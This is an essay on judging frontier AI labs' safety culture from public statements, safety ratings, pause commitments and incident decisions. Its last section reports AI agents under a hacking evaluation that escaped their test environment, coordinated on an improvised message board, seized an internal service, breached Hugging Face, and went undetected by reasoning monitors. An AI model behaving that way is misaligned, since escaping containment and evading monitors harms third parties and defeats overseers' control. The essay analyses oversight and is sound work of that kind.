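# Judging the internal culture of a frontier AI lab from outside and from the boardroom

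## What a lab's internal culture is and what would show it

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. A lab's internal culture consists of the habits and assumptions its staff share about how to work, such as what counts as a good reason to delay, who may contradict whom, and which problems can wait. Safety culture is the part that determines how much weight safety gets in daily work. Most people with a stake in a lab's culture never work there or see it only from the boardroom, so they have to infer it from documents, decisions and what staff tell them.

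Directors, regulators, job applicants, journalists and funders judge a lab's culture for different reasons. Directors, the members of the board that oversees management, decide whether to rely on what executives tell them, whether to hold back a release and, in the extreme, whether to replace the chief executive. Regulators decide where to look and what to demand. In the EU, the European Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and recall them were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Bank supervisors can examine culture closely. The European Central Bank (ECB), for example, assesses a bank's risk culture by interviewing board members, sitting in on board meetings and reading minutes. Job applicants decide whether to join. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which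 applies the lessons of industrial disasters to AI, observes that leading developers can choose their employer and do move when they think a firm is unserious about safety. Journalists decide which accounts to publish, and funders decide whether to invest and on what conditions. The consequences of misjudging a lab can range from an applicant taking a job and later resigning to a regulator leaving a dangerous model on the market.

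### Safety culture and safety climate

An advisory group to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster, and people in the nuclear industry took it up before anyone had settled what it meant. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and in individuals, which ensure that safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". The group accepted that attitudes are intangible but argued that they have tangible effects, which an observer can use to test for them. It also held that good procedures are not enough if people carry them out mechanically.

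The group expected every organisation to answer its description with "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of more searching questions. For example, do staff follow procedures strictly even when quicker methods are available? Can anyone identify a promotion that depended on the candidate's attitude to safety?

Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what staff say about safety at one moment, usually in answer to a questionnaire. Climate is easier to measure than the rest of culture, according to *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, a study of a survey for hospital staff, but surveys generally miss behaviour, values and competencies. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably. *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare* counts more than 51 proposed definitions of safety culture, and some researchers say the concept has "the definitional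 precision of a cloud". The distinction between climate and culture is still useful for a frontier lab, because a popular launch or a leadership crisis could change survey answers within a week without changing working habits.

### Three levels of culture, and who can reach them

The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein gave the standard account of why culture is hard to observe. His *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010) sorts culture into three levels by how visible each is.

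Visible practices, which Schein called artifacts, include offices, rituals, organisation charts, everyday behaviour and climate. Anyone present can see them, but they are hard to interpret. Schein's example is that the Egyptians and the Mayans both built pyramids, but the Egyptians used them as tombs and the Mayans used them as temples as well. At Meta, the chief operating officer named a conference room "Only Good News", which Kroll and colleagues take as a sign that product problems ranked below revenue and growth. A visitor could read the name, but would have to ask someone who had brought bad news into the room whether it was a joke or an instruction.

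Stated values are what an organisation says it believes. Some of them guide conduct, and others are aspirations or rationalisations. Schein notes that Hewlett-Packard professed teamwork and consensus, while engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. At a frontier lab the clearest example is the published safety framework, in which the company explains which risks it will accept and what it will do about the others. Readers can learn from it what the lab has promised, but not what managers will do when keeping the promise costs a quarter's revenue.

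Underlying assumptions are beliefs that people have stopped noticing they hold. A value becomes an assumption when acting on it keeps working, until staff forget it was ever open to debate and regard anyone who questions it as a foreigner or a crank. At an AI lab, one likely assumption is that the company is in a race and that any delay would let somebody worse take the lead. Kroll and colleagues list "AI race" framing among the symptoms of a permanent rush. If this belief had become an assumption, nobody would bother to argue for speed, and a colleague who proposed waiting six months would seem naive.

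Outsiders can read nearly all of a lab's stated values, because the lab publishes them, and can see some of its practices, such as release dates, products and departures. Directors see more of the practices through internal reports and meetings with executives, though managers prepare most of that material. Staff take the lab's assumptions for granted, so they have trouble describing them. In *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Schein proposes that an insider who holds the assumptions work with an outsider who knows what to ask. A third-party assessor, meaning an outside organisation that a lab lets examine its models, records or practices, can fill the outsider's role if staff are free to talk. So can a regulator with powers of inspection, or a journalist with several sources inside.

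Someone without that access can still look for conflicts between what an organisation does and what it professes, and then work out what drives the conduct, as Schein advises in a passage that *Nuclear Safety Culture* reproduces. Guessing at assumptions from practices alone is riskier, because observers project their own experience. For example, a person who associates informality with idleness will see a noisy, informal office as inefficient.

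### Several cultures in one lab

A culture belongs to a group of people with a shared history, and a company may contain many such groups. In the MIT Sloan Management Review article, Schein argues that stable divisions, sites and ranks each develop their own culture, that these cultures can conflict, and that engineers, scientists and managers bring others from their professions. He expects a strong common culture only where membership is stable and people have come through difficult problems together. Very young companies, and those that keep losing senior executives, tend to have weak cultures. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and xAI in 2023, so by Schein's criteria an observer should expect culture to vary a good deal between teams.

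A safety researcher and a product engineer at the same lab may therefore give opposite accounts and both be accurate. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire* addresses the same difficulty in hospitals by analysing results by clinical area as well as by individual, since each area generally has its own managers and outcomes. Testimony about "the culture" of a lab is of limited use until one knows which team the witness worked in, and when.

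### How a careful organisation drifts

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven crew members died. Cold had stiffened the O-rings, rubber seals between the segments of the booster rockets. Engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first blamed the disaster on misconduct by "amoral, calculating managers", as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In the archives she found that the agency had consistently followed its own decision procedure.

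Her explanation was the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts departures from its own standards because nothing terrible follows from them. Vaughan describes the process in *System Effects*. Shuttles had been returning with eroded O-rings for years. Engineers examined the damage, made a repair and judged the risk acceptable, and the next safe landing seemed to prove them right. The warnings were easy to discount because a clean flight would follow a bad one, or the circumstances looked too unusual to recur, or the damage appeared so often that it became a sign of normal operation. Each judgement passed up the hierarchy and formed the basis for the next. NASA stopped flights for unmistakable dangers such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule and budget left no room for a full analysis of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. In 2003 the agency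 lost Columbia and another seven people after years of accepting foam debris in the same way. Days after the accident the programme manager told reporters, "We were comfortable with it," while holding up a piece of foam.

Everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, and the formal launch reviews were open and adversarial. But the reviewers failed to step in because they depended on the project teams for information and analysis, a condition Vaughan calls structural secrecy. NASA's internal safety office relied on the agency for money and authority, and its external safety panel was independent but inspected too rarely.

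Sincere staff at an AI lab can be wrong about their own workplace. Suppose a lab cuts a two-week safety test to one week for an urgent release, sees no harm, and plans one week for the next model. No one there would report a violation, and staff would say in a survey that they were satisfied. An observer would notice the change only by comparing the present rule with the old one.

### Questions that evidence can answer

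Regulators have tried to break culture into parts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines nuclear safety culture as values and behaviours that put safety ahead of competing goals. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, in force since 2011, has nine traits:

- leaders who show commitment to safety in their decisions
- prompt identification and correction of problems
- personal accountability
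- work processes that maintain safety
- continuous learning
- freedom to raise concerns without fear of retaliation
- communication that keeps its focus on safety
- trust and respect
- a questioning attitude.

The NRC considers these traits most important when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost. It expects them of the companies it licenses but does not require them, as Lochbaum (2014) complained in *NRC and Safety Culture*.

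The EU's counterpart for AI is Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice through which developers of the most advanced models can comply with the EU's AI Act. The chairs of the drafting group assumed that it would concern 5 to 15 companies. Signatories undertake to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the measure gives seven examples of indicators:

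- leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly explaining the company's safety framework to staff
- people can communicate clearly about risk decisions and challenge them
- staff who assess risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework
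- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports
- the company informs workers every year of its whistleblower protection policy and makes the policy easy to find
- the company does not retaliate against people who, on reasonable grounds, take information about serious risks to the authorities.

An "and/or" joins the items, so a signatory need not meet them all. Several are also easy to meet. For example, any lab can post a whistleblower policy on its website. Others, such as the NRC's trust and respect, are too general for an outsider to check. Six narrower questions, drawn mainly from the two lists, must be answered with events and records.

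1. Who can stop a training run or a release, and has that person ever done so? (A training run is the long computation that produces a model.) A suitable answer consists of a name or a committee, a written power and an occasion of its use. Measure 8.1 of the European Commission text separates the executive who monitors risk from those who run research and products. If nobody has ever used the power, the lab may have had no serious problems, or the power may exist only on paper.

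2. What happens to a person who objects? This corresponds to the NRC's trait on raising concerns and to the Code's indicators on challenge and retaliation. The evidence lies in the later careers of people who objected, and in any contract that forbids them to criticise the company.

3. Does a launch date move for a safety finding? The question comes from the NRC's emphasis on conflicts with schedule. None of the Code's seven indicators mentions deadlines. An answer needs the planned date, the finding and the actual date.

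4. What becomes of a reported problem? Useful records include the number of reports, the time from report to repair, and whether the repair came before or after outsiders learned of the fault. An empty reporting channel is ambiguous, since staff may have nothing to report or may be afraid to report it.

5. What do managers reward? Promotions and bonuses are part of the answer. So is the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power, the four resources that Measure 8.2 covers.

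6. Do written standards hold when a model comes close to breaching them? Vaughan's work is the reason to check. Signatories of the Code must log every change to their safety framework, with the reasons and the date, so a regulator can follow the drift from version to version.

Outsiders can often make progress on the third and sixth questions using public documents, but they depend on current and former staff for the second. Almost all the records that would settle the fourth and fifth are inside the company, where directors can demand them.

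### The objection that culture is not a component

Kroll and colleagues describe safety culture as a product of history and power within an organisation, which determines which safety actions people there regard as possible or legitimate. They object to treating it as something a company can install, a point they borrow from the sociologist Susan Silbey, who noticed that engineers tend to regard culture as an operating system. Practices copied into the wrong setting do little. For example, a company can appoint an official critic, but experiments have found that devil's advocates have limited effects when their dissent is not authentic or when colleagues see it as a procedural exercise. Documentation can also become a ritual that does not reduce risk.

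The objection is sound when applied to installing a culture, since a lab could adopt all seven of the Code's examples and carry on as before. It also applies to adding up answers into a score, because a company that knows how the score works can produce the items on it. The nuclear bodies were wary of such scoring too. The IAEA group offered its questions for self-examination and warned against using them as a yes/no checklist, and the NRC (2011) stated in a brochure that its traits "were not developed for inspection purposes".

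Kroll and colleagues focus on whether an organisation has agreed in advance to treat a concern as decisive, which outsiders can check if they have access. Their example is site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large internet services running. Leaders agree beforehand how much failure they will tolerate, and teams delay new features when a service exceeds that limit. Executives can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. A file of these reviews would be good evidence about a lab, provided nobody had compiled it for show.

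### How much a piece of evidence is worth

The likelihood ratio is a measure of how far a piece of evidence should move an observer. It compares how probable the evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

Take the claim that a lab puts safety first when doing so is costly, and suppose an observer begins at even odds. The figures here are invented. If 90% of labs that fit the claim publish a whistleblower policy, and 75% of the others do too, the ratio is 1.2, and finding the policy raises the observer's confidence from 50% to about 55%. Now suppose that 40% of the labs that fit the claim have publicly delayed a major launch over a safety finding, against 5% of the others. The ratio is 8, and confidence rises to about 89%. (Several pieces of evidence together need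 more care, since they may share a source.)

The absence of a delay is much weaker evidence against the claim. On the same figures, 60% of the labs that fit the claim and 95% of the others would have no such delay. That gives a ratio of about 0.63, which lowers the observer's confidence only to 39%.

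## What public statements and safety ratings can tell

There are too few frontier labs to test statistically whether their stated values match what staff experience, but researchers have run such tests on ordinary companies.

### Stated values in ordinary companies

*The value of corporate culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) examines whether a company's performance is related to the values it advertises or to what employees think of its managers. For the working paper (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013), the economists read the websites of the large American companies in the S&P 500 in 2011 and found that 85% had a section on values or culture. About 80% advertised innovation, and 70% advertised integrity or something similar, such as honesty. The companies that advertised integrity were no more profitable than the others, the stock market did not value them more highly relative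 to their assets, and they faced class-action lawsuits just as often. They did have more satisfied customers, possibly because companies write these pages for customers. The economists also suggested that many of the advertised values mean little, since a company can easily claim integrity on its website.

Employees' opinions were more informative. The economists used Great Place to Work Institute surveys of about 410,000 full-time employees at 679 companies between 2007 and 2011. Employees rated two statements from 1 to 5: "Management's actions match its words" and "Management is honest and ethical in its business practices". When perceived integrity was one standard deviation higher, profitability was 0.09 standard deviations higher and market value relative to assets was 0.19 standard deviations higher. Contented employees might rate everything favourably, so the economists adjusted for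 answers to a statement that has little to do with integrity, "This is a physically safe place to work". The relationship remained, but it is modest and does not prove that integrity causes profit. The sample is also not representative, because most of the companies had applied for a place on a list of the best employers.

*The Value of Corporate Values*, an early draft by Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2011), made a more direct comparison and found that the values companies advertised were uncorrelated with those held by employees or even managers.

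Sull and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result with different data in *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (MIT Sloan Management Review). They compared the official values of more than 500 large organisations with 1.2 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers anonymously. For each of nine common values, they ranked companies within their industries, giving the value more weight if a company listed few others. They then compared the rankings with how favourably employees wrote about that value. All nine correlations were very weak, and four were negative, including those for collaboration and diversity.

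Glassdoor reviewers choose to write, so they may not be typical of their colleagues. But the two studies measured employees' views in different ways, and neither found that a company's official values predicted those views.

### Why a common statement says little

A statement that nearly every company makes must have a likelihood ratio close to one. Suppose half of all companies live up to their stated values, all of those publish a values statement, and 85% of companies overall publish one. Then 70% of the other half must also publish one. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, which would raise an observer's confidence that a company lives up to its values from 50% to 59%. This is the most favourable case. If both groups publish at the same rate, as the weak correlations suggest, the ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing.

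A missing policy can be more informative than a published one. In the invented figures used earlier, 90% of the labs that put safety first publish a whistleblower policy, and 75% of the others do. Finding no policy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 10 ÷ 25, or 0.4, which lowers confidence that a lab puts safety first from 50% to 29%. This makes it useful to know which labs have no safety framework or whistleblower policy, even though having one proves little.

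### How graders turn a framework into a percentage

Frontier labs publish documents that are longer and more specific than a page of values, and several organisations grade them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. It uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Risk culture is one of six headings under governance, alongside decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, and transparency.

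For each criterion, the graders look for passages in the framework that match a checklist, then give a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). A firm commitment earns a higher score than a phrase such as "may consider". Other researchers then check that the scores are consistent between companies.

Stelling and colleagues, for example, gave Meta 41% for risk modelling, which means working out how a danger could turn into actual harm. This was the highest score of the twelve companies. Meta explains in its framework that it works out threat scenarios for every catastrophic outcome on its list, and it describes some of them, including one in which an AI system breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. The score is an average over several criteria, and on some of them every company did badly. None published probabilities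 or severity scores for its scenarios, and none scored above 10% for using the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to improve those scenarios.

The 41% measures how much of a recommended process Meta has described in public, not whether the scenarios are realistic or whether anyone at Meta consulted them before a release. Scores for risk culture have the same limitation, because the graders could rely only on the company's own framework.

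Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can err in both directions. They will be too low for a lab with careful habits but a thin document, and too high for one that writes a good document and ignores it. xAI, for instance, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Without an independent audit, an outsider cannot tell which labs are underrated or overrated.

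A company may also score better if it knows what the graders want. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and the graders disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. G42's score might reflect bias or good advice, but neither would be evidence about its culture.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute published only their average grades. Readers can therefore see the evidence and the average grades, but can't tell how the experts got from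 one to the other.

The governance and accountability area has four indicators. One covers a company's legal structure, and the other three cover whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns.

Only the policy quality score is easy to reconstruct. The institute's staff rated each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, giving 0 where they found no information. They averaged the items within each of five groups, then averaged the groups. Anthropic scored 8.25 for reporting channels, 7 for protection against retaliation, 3 for investigations, 0 for checking that the system works, and 10 for provisions specific to AI, for an overall score of 5.7.

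The institute gathered some of its evidence by questionnaire. It asked the companies whether their contracts contain clauses that might deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI answered that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures but exempt reports made internally or to regulators. It said it uses non-disparagement agreements, which forbid a person to criticise the company, only in specific cases where the restriction is mutual. OpenAI scored 7 out of 10 for exempting safety concerns from such contracts, while Anthropic and Google scored 9 and Meta scored 0. OpenAI's 7 means that it describes a fairly narrow restriction, but does not show whether an engineer with a serious worry would believe the exemption applied to her.

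The questionnaire matters most for Google, which has no public whistleblower policy. Google scored 5.6, almost the same as Anthropic, largely because of what it told the Future of Life Institute about a document that outsiders cannot read. The institute says it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

None of the nine companies in the Index received any points for measuring how well its reporting system works, for example by tracking how long investigations take or how often staff appeal against the outcome. This shows that none of them publishes such figures, so readers can learn almost nothing from the Index about what happens after someone reports a problem.

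The indicator closest to culture covers how companies have treated people who raised concerns. The institute suggests that good practice means an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. The evidence sheets for the nine companies cite no such survey. They consist mostly of news reports, lawsuits and changes to contracts, so a company that journalists rarely write about can look better than it is. The sheets list no publicly reported retaliation at Anthropic since mid-2025, and none at all at DeepSeek or Mistral. Some of the experts thought there was little to evaluate at DeepSeek and Mistral, while others noted the absence of incidents. Both companies received an F for governance.

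Meta's entry shows how far policy and conduct can diverge. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta 10 out of 10 for listing the kinds of retaliation it prohibits. But Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee who wrote a memoir, and the experts judged that this and other attempts to suppress dissent outweighed the policy. The institute concedes that its focus on documents may undervalue "crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

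The five best-known American and British labs compare as follows on the two ratings. The percentages come from Stelling and colleagues, who graded an earlier version of Anthropic's framework than the one now in force. The letter grades and whistleblowing scores come from the Future of Life Institute.

| Lab | Framework, overall | Framework, governance | Index, overall | Index, governance | Whistleblower policy (0–10) |
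|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ | 4.7 |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F | 1.0 |

Anthropic leads in every column and xAI is last in most of them. The institute drew on SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its own grades on safety frameworks, so agreement between the two ratings is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent ones would be.

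### What makes a statement informative

A public statement is good evidence if a lab that did not mean it would be unlikely to make it. This is more often true when the statement is specific and checkable, when making it requires the lab to give something up, and when the lab could be punished if it is false.

Many commitments in the safety frameworks are too vague for anyone to show that a company has broken them. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

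Anthropic publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models, and this disclosure is specific and checkable. The programmer Simon Willison examined the prompts and reported that they leave out the descriptions of the tools available to the model. Anthropic deserves some credit for a disclosure detailed enough for an outsider to find a gap in it. But publishing a prompt takes little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if safety required a large one.

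California's SB 53, a frontier AI law passed in 2025, forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. The largest developers must also publish their frameworks and may not mislead the public about whether they comply with them. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Fines can reach $1 million per violation and also apply when a large developer breaks its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

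The rule should make some statements more credible. A lab that falsely says it ran a particular test before a release now takes a legal risk, and an employee protected by the same law could report the lie. The rule adds much less credibility to general claims, since a prosecutor could hardly prove that safety is not a company's priority. It also doesn't address the kind of drift that Vaughan found at NASA, where people sincerely believed they were following their own rules. The fine is small for companies of this size. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 valued xAI at about $250 billion.

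Penalties may lead companies to promise less, because a lab that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to replace "we will" with "we may". Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can create legal exposure, but argue that this exposure is the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide.

### Anthropic's revised pause commitment

Keeping a promise to stop work if a model becomes too dangerous would require sacrifice, so such a promise ought to be among the most informative statements a lab can make. Anthropic made one in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, it replaced the commitment to pause unilaterally with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.

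The case for the change is that a lab that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. Anthropic has since said it supports the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. As the Future of Life Institute describes it, this would require several well-funded companies in different countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms each could verify.

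Experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel objected that if every lab waits for the others, none will move first, and each can cite its competitors as a reason to relax its own standards. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, told the institute that companies had abandoned earlier commitments to release systems only with safety measures suited to their capabilities.

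Both sides have a point, and the revision alone does not reveal Anthropic's motives. A lab that sincerely thought a solitary pause would be futile would make this change, and so would a lab that wanted to avoid the sacrifice. Anthropic deserves credit for changing the text openly instead of leaving in place a promise it no longer intended to honour. But the original promise is now weaker evidence, because the company could withdraw it before it required much sacrifice. Any other commitment that a lab can rewrite by itself is weaker evidence for the same reason.

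OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, so the retreat does not distinguish Anthropic from its main rivals. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 omitted. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

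Anthropic still received the highest grade for its safety framework in the 2026 Index, a B-. The experts praised the detail of its definitions and thresholds, the named officer responsible for the policy and the provision for outside reviews. These are real strengths, but someone who saw only the grade would not know that the company had given up its most demanding commitment.

### The case for ratings

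Supporters argue that ratings improve what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to make safety practices visible and comparable, so that companies under pressure to put profit first also have a reputation to protect. Answering its questionnaire is one of the 37 indicators, so replying helps a company's rating. Five companies replied for the December 2025 edition, and Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called this a win for transparency. In 2026, five of nine replied, but xAI no longer did.

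It is harder to show that ratings change what companies do. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the two editions after publishing a fuller framework. But legal deadlines in the United States and the EU were approaching, so Meta might have written the framework anyway.

Ratings also weaken the excuse that a commitment is impractical. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company which copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, compared with a median of 18%. For governance, the figures were 75% and 20%. Each provision was already in place at some company, so a lab that refuses one has to explain why it cannot do the same.

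Readers can compare labs fairly only if they know what the graders assessed. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The rankings differ because AI Lab Watch also counts published research and model cards, while the SaferAI team graded only the labs' frameworks, and Google DeepMind's framework relies more than Meta's on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Both rankings are valid, but the first suits readers interested in written commitments and the second suits those interested in research output.

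The individual findings are more useful than the totals for judging culture. Several concern who can stop a release. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could halt a deployment without executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions, and xAI's does not specify who makes them. A job applicant or a new director could raise any of these findings with the company and ask when someone last used the power to stop a release.

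## What a lab's decisions and incidents show

Decisions are usually better evidence of culture than statements, because a careless lab has little reason to delay a product or leave expensive computers idle. An outsider can judge a decision in four steps:

1. Find the decision, with its date and, if possible, the team that made it. Decisions to carry on count too, although labs seldom announce them.
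2. Find what the lab knew at the time, leaving out whatever it learned later.
3. Find what the lab gave up, such as money, time, computing power or reputation.
4. Ask whether a careless lab would have done the same. If so, the decision is weak evidence of care, however much it cost.

Most of the decisions that matter are internal. Serious incidents are useful to outsiders because they push labs to publish some of the record.

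### The decisions before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that can act by using software tools.) OpenAI had turned off some of its models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes several earlier occasions when staff saw signs of trouble.

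In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using the message board and a shared internal service to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped.

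On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared service, responders discovered that the agents had also gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline that day and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know on 5 July that the message board existed, though responders had identified it eight days earlier.

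OpenAI decided on 27 June to continue the test. The staff knew about the alarm, the message board and the movement through the network, but not that the agents would attack another company. They may have thought that an alarm about hacking was normal during a hacking test, though OpenAI's account of that day gives no reason for their advice. Stopping would have interrupted the test. A careless lab would almost certainly have continued, and some careful labs might have made the same mistake, so the decision is moderate evidence against OpenAI. It would be weaker evidence if stopping had had major drawbacks, because even a careful lab sometimes has good reason to refuse a precaution with major drawbacks.

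Knowing what happened next makes the advice look worse. It would have been just as good or bad if the agents had gone no further, though few people would have heard of it. The response on 5 July, which took a compromised service offline within a day, was sound even though a worse breach followed. The decision to restart two days later is more open to criticism, because by then OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal system. The responders fixed the damage they understood and let the work continue, much as NASA kept flying shuttles after its engineers came to accept O-ring erosion as a tolerable risk.

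### One person's error, a missing tool or a shared habit

The advice of 27 June was one of several lapses over six weeks. A team had seen warning signs a month earlier, and the evaluations restarted after a confirmed compromise. OpenAI does not say whether the same people were involved each time. If the lapses occurred in different parts of the company, they would suggest a problem with how OpenAI handled such warnings rather than one tired person's mistake.

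Some of the failure came from gaps in monitoring. OpenAI's monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down as it works, covered many large training runs and most internal coding agents but not these evaluations, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its monitoring, so the system it had in July might have done less well.

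A missing tool can also be evidence of culture, since somebody decides what to monitor first. OpenAI already had the technology but had given priority to other work. Anthropic made a similar choice. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's security drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The company generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts, after the tests had finished. Both labs seem to have assumed that a test environment was a fairly safe place for a dangerous model, the kind of belief Schein called an underlying assumption. Because they shared it, the gap in monitoring is weak evidence that one has a better culture than the other.

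The rules were unclear as well. OpenAI has since promised to specify who can stop a run, who can approve restarting it and which teams must respond. It is also building a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company. An employee who wanted to stop the test on 27 June may therefore have lacked clear authority or a quick way to do it. Managers are more responsible for that than whoever was on call.

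For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's new rule is that staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They no longer need to show that something is wrong before they stop. Kroll and colleagues recommend something similar, agreeing in advance to treat a concern as decisive. The rule is mostly a promise for now, and the first time it interrupts an expensive training run will be better evidence of the lab's culture.

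To tell a one-off error from a habit, it would help to know what the late-May team did with its observation, what instructions the on-call staff had, and whether anyone disagreed with them. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers who investigated the breach to look only at 7 to 13 July. The public account of the May and June decisions is therefore OpenAI's own.

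### A pause under pressure

OpenAI's response after the breach disrupted its own work much more. On 25 July it stopped all work with the model mainly responsible. In an August statement, OpenAI said it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold, but smaller runs and product work continued.

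OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in improving its safeguards, but published no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for its investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a leading lab. The delay to the largest run may have mattered far more, but an outsider can't estimate its cost without knowing when OpenAI had planned to start the run.

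A careless lab might well have paused too, because the breach was public and more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry thought the letter had directly caused the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two companies seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety.

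Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of labs that put safety first would pause after such an incident, as would 60% of other labs. The pause would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, compared with 8 for the voluntary delay in the earlier example, and would raise an observer's confidence that the lab puts safety first from 50% to 60%. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign, and adds that market pressure could limit how long such efforts last. Her view is compatible with a ratio of 1.5. The pause is some evidence that the lab cares about safety, and it may have reduced risk whatever the motive.

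OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to such a step over cyber concerns. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so dealing with that incident did not strictly require the delay, but OpenAI made the decision under the same public scrutiny. Astra was OpenAI's flagship model by mid-October, but the original release date was unclear, so outsiders can't calculate how many weeks the delay lasted.

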